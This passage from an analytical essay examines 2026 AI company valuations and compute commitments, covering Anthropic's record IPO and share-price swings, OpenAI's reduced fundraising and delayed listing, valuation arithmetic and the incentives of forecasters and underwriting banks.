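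The memory makers are an example of a slower change. By late November, Micron's shares had lost half their value since the summer, although memory prices were still rising and SK Hynix had reported an 80% operating margin. Investors apparently did not expect those profits to last. Margins for the current quarter rose while multiples fell, and the fall in multiples had the bigger effect on share prices.

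### Anthropic's listing and OpenAI's wait

Private companies don't have a daily share price, so the value of an AI developer used to change only when it raised money. The two leaders' valuations have varied a lot in 2026:

| Date | Company | Valuation | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI | $852 billion | private investment |
| May | Anthropic | $965 billion | private investment |
| September | OpenAI | $1.4 trillion | target for new investment |
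| October | OpenAI | $1.25 trillion | reduced target |
| 18 November | Anthropic | about $1.5 trillion | offer price of $83 a share |
| 19 November | Anthropic | about $2 trillion | first trade, at $111.50 |
| 19 November | Anthropic | about $1.75 trillion | close, just over $97 |
| 24 November | Anthropic | under $1.5 trillion | below the offer price |

Anthropic (2026) submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June and published a full version on 26 October. Its share sale raised a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* (Hindustan Times) gives the valuation at the offer price, and *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) gives the first day's close. By the following Tuesday, the shares were below $83 (Business Today, *Nasdaq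 falls as Nvidia slides over 7%, AI stocks retreat*). The company's value had moved by half a trillion dollars in four trading days, far too much to be explained by anything learned about its future use of compute in that time.

Suppose investors value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, want a 12% annual return, and will pay 25 times its profit at the end of 2030. Anthropic would have to be worth $2.4 trillion by then, which would require $94 billion of profit. If it kept 25% of its revenue as profit, it would need about $380 billion of revenue, which means growing 54% a year from the third quarter's annualised $67 billion. If it kept only 11%, its adjusted operating margin in that quarter according to thezvi, it would need about $860 billion of revenue and 89% annual growth.

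Those figures fit the compute that Anthropic has ordered, so its shareholders and suppliers are betting on a company of roughly the same size. If compute took 40% of $380 billion, the annual bill would be about $150 billion. Anthropic's existing contracts already imply bills averaging about $117 billion a year between late 2027 and the end of 2030.

Investors had to work this out largely from the contracts. IBTimes UK reported that the October filing blacked out the total of some commitments, and Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reported that it left the annualised revenue figure blank. For the wider market, Anthropic cited the research firm IDC's estimate that AI will have a cumulative economic impact of $22.5 trillion through 2031, and added that this was probably too low, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Economic impact isn't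 the same as revenue for AI companies, so investors can infer little from the estimate about how much compute Anthropic will need.

Anthropic's compute contracts can make the company look more or less valuable. An optimist sees them as a sign of how much demand Anthropic expects, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, called them a "$441 billion asterisk" on a thriving business.

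OpenAI has used compute more openly to sell itself. In its April memo, it told investors that its growth in capacity was "materially ahead and widening" compared with Anthropic's, taekim reported. Investors still valued Anthropic more highly in May. Based on OpenAI's estimates of the two companies' power capacity at the end of 2025, they valued Anthropic at about $690 billion per gigawatt, compared with $450 billion for OpenAI in March. Revenue growth seems to have mattered more to them than computing capacity.

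OpenAI cut its target valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion in October after some investors refused to pay the higher price, according to the Financial Times (cited in Rai, *Why is OpenAI lowering its valuation to $1.25 trn*, 2026). It also cut the amount it wanted to raise from $30 billion to at most $20 billion (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). By 2 December it had about $11 billion of that (Radar Digital, *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO*, 2026). It now expects to list its shares in the first half of 2027. Sam Altman has said that OpenAI needs more time to work on safety first, but *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026) reported in June that he was holding out for a higher valuation.

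A lower valuation can in turn reduce the compute a developer buys. The $10 billion that OpenAI cut from its fundraising target would pay for about ten weeks of computing at its planned 2026 spending rate. Some investors may provide compute as well as cash. Funds based in the United Arab Emirates were in talks to help lead the round, and the deal could give OpenAI first refusal on new capacity that its partners build there.

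### Who gains from a high forecast

Many companies that publish compute forecasts make money when others believe them. If Nvidia persuades cloud owners that a gigawatt can earn $40 billion a year, they have more reason to order its chips. SK Hynix similarly benefits from forecasts of a long memory shortage, and OpenAI benefits from low estimates of Anthropic's capacity.

Banks have a similar conflict. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led Anthropic's share sale with twenty other banks, and Goldman is also leading OpenAI's planned listing. A 1% fee on Anthropic's sale would have come to more than $800 million. Bank shares fell in June on news of a possible delay to OpenAI's listing, which suggests investors thought the fees mattered. Banks keep their analysts formally separate from the staff who sell shares, but an analyst who forecasts a collapse in AI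 spending may still make those colleagues' work harder.

These incentives can also favour low forecasts. A cloud owner that wants cheaper chips gains if Nvidia expects weak demand, and executives like to set targets they can beat. In recent years, companies have spent more than their published plans said they would. A forecaster with a stake in the outcome can still be right, so it makes more sense to check the assumptions than to subtract a fixed amount for bias.

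The best reason to trust buyers' compute forecasts is that the buyers have committed money to them. Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade, according to IBTimes UK, and owed more than $410 billion of that whether or not it used the capacity. The $410 billion equals six years of Anthropic's revenue at the third quarter's rate. Few companies would sign such contracts just to impress shareholders. Some of Oracle's customers have also agreed to pay early for chips, according to TradingPedia, and SK Hynix collects deposits.

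Anthropic's founders also planned to keep most of their shares. Mint reported that each planned to sell about 3.4 million in the offering, which is under 1.5% of the 230 to 246 million that each held, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* (2026).

Cash paid in advance is much stronger evidence than a promise. A developer that promises $300 billion and then goes bankrupt never pays most of it, so the promise costs its shareholders less than it seems to. If shareholders expect either to become very rich or to lose everything, the developer may sensibly order more compute than a cautious buyer would. The evidence is even weaker if the supplier has lent or guaranteed the money, as Broadcom has for Anthropic's chips.

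Even a large cash payment shows only that the buyer believes its own forecast. That forecast can still be wrong, as it was when telecom companies trusted their forecasts and laid too much fibre.
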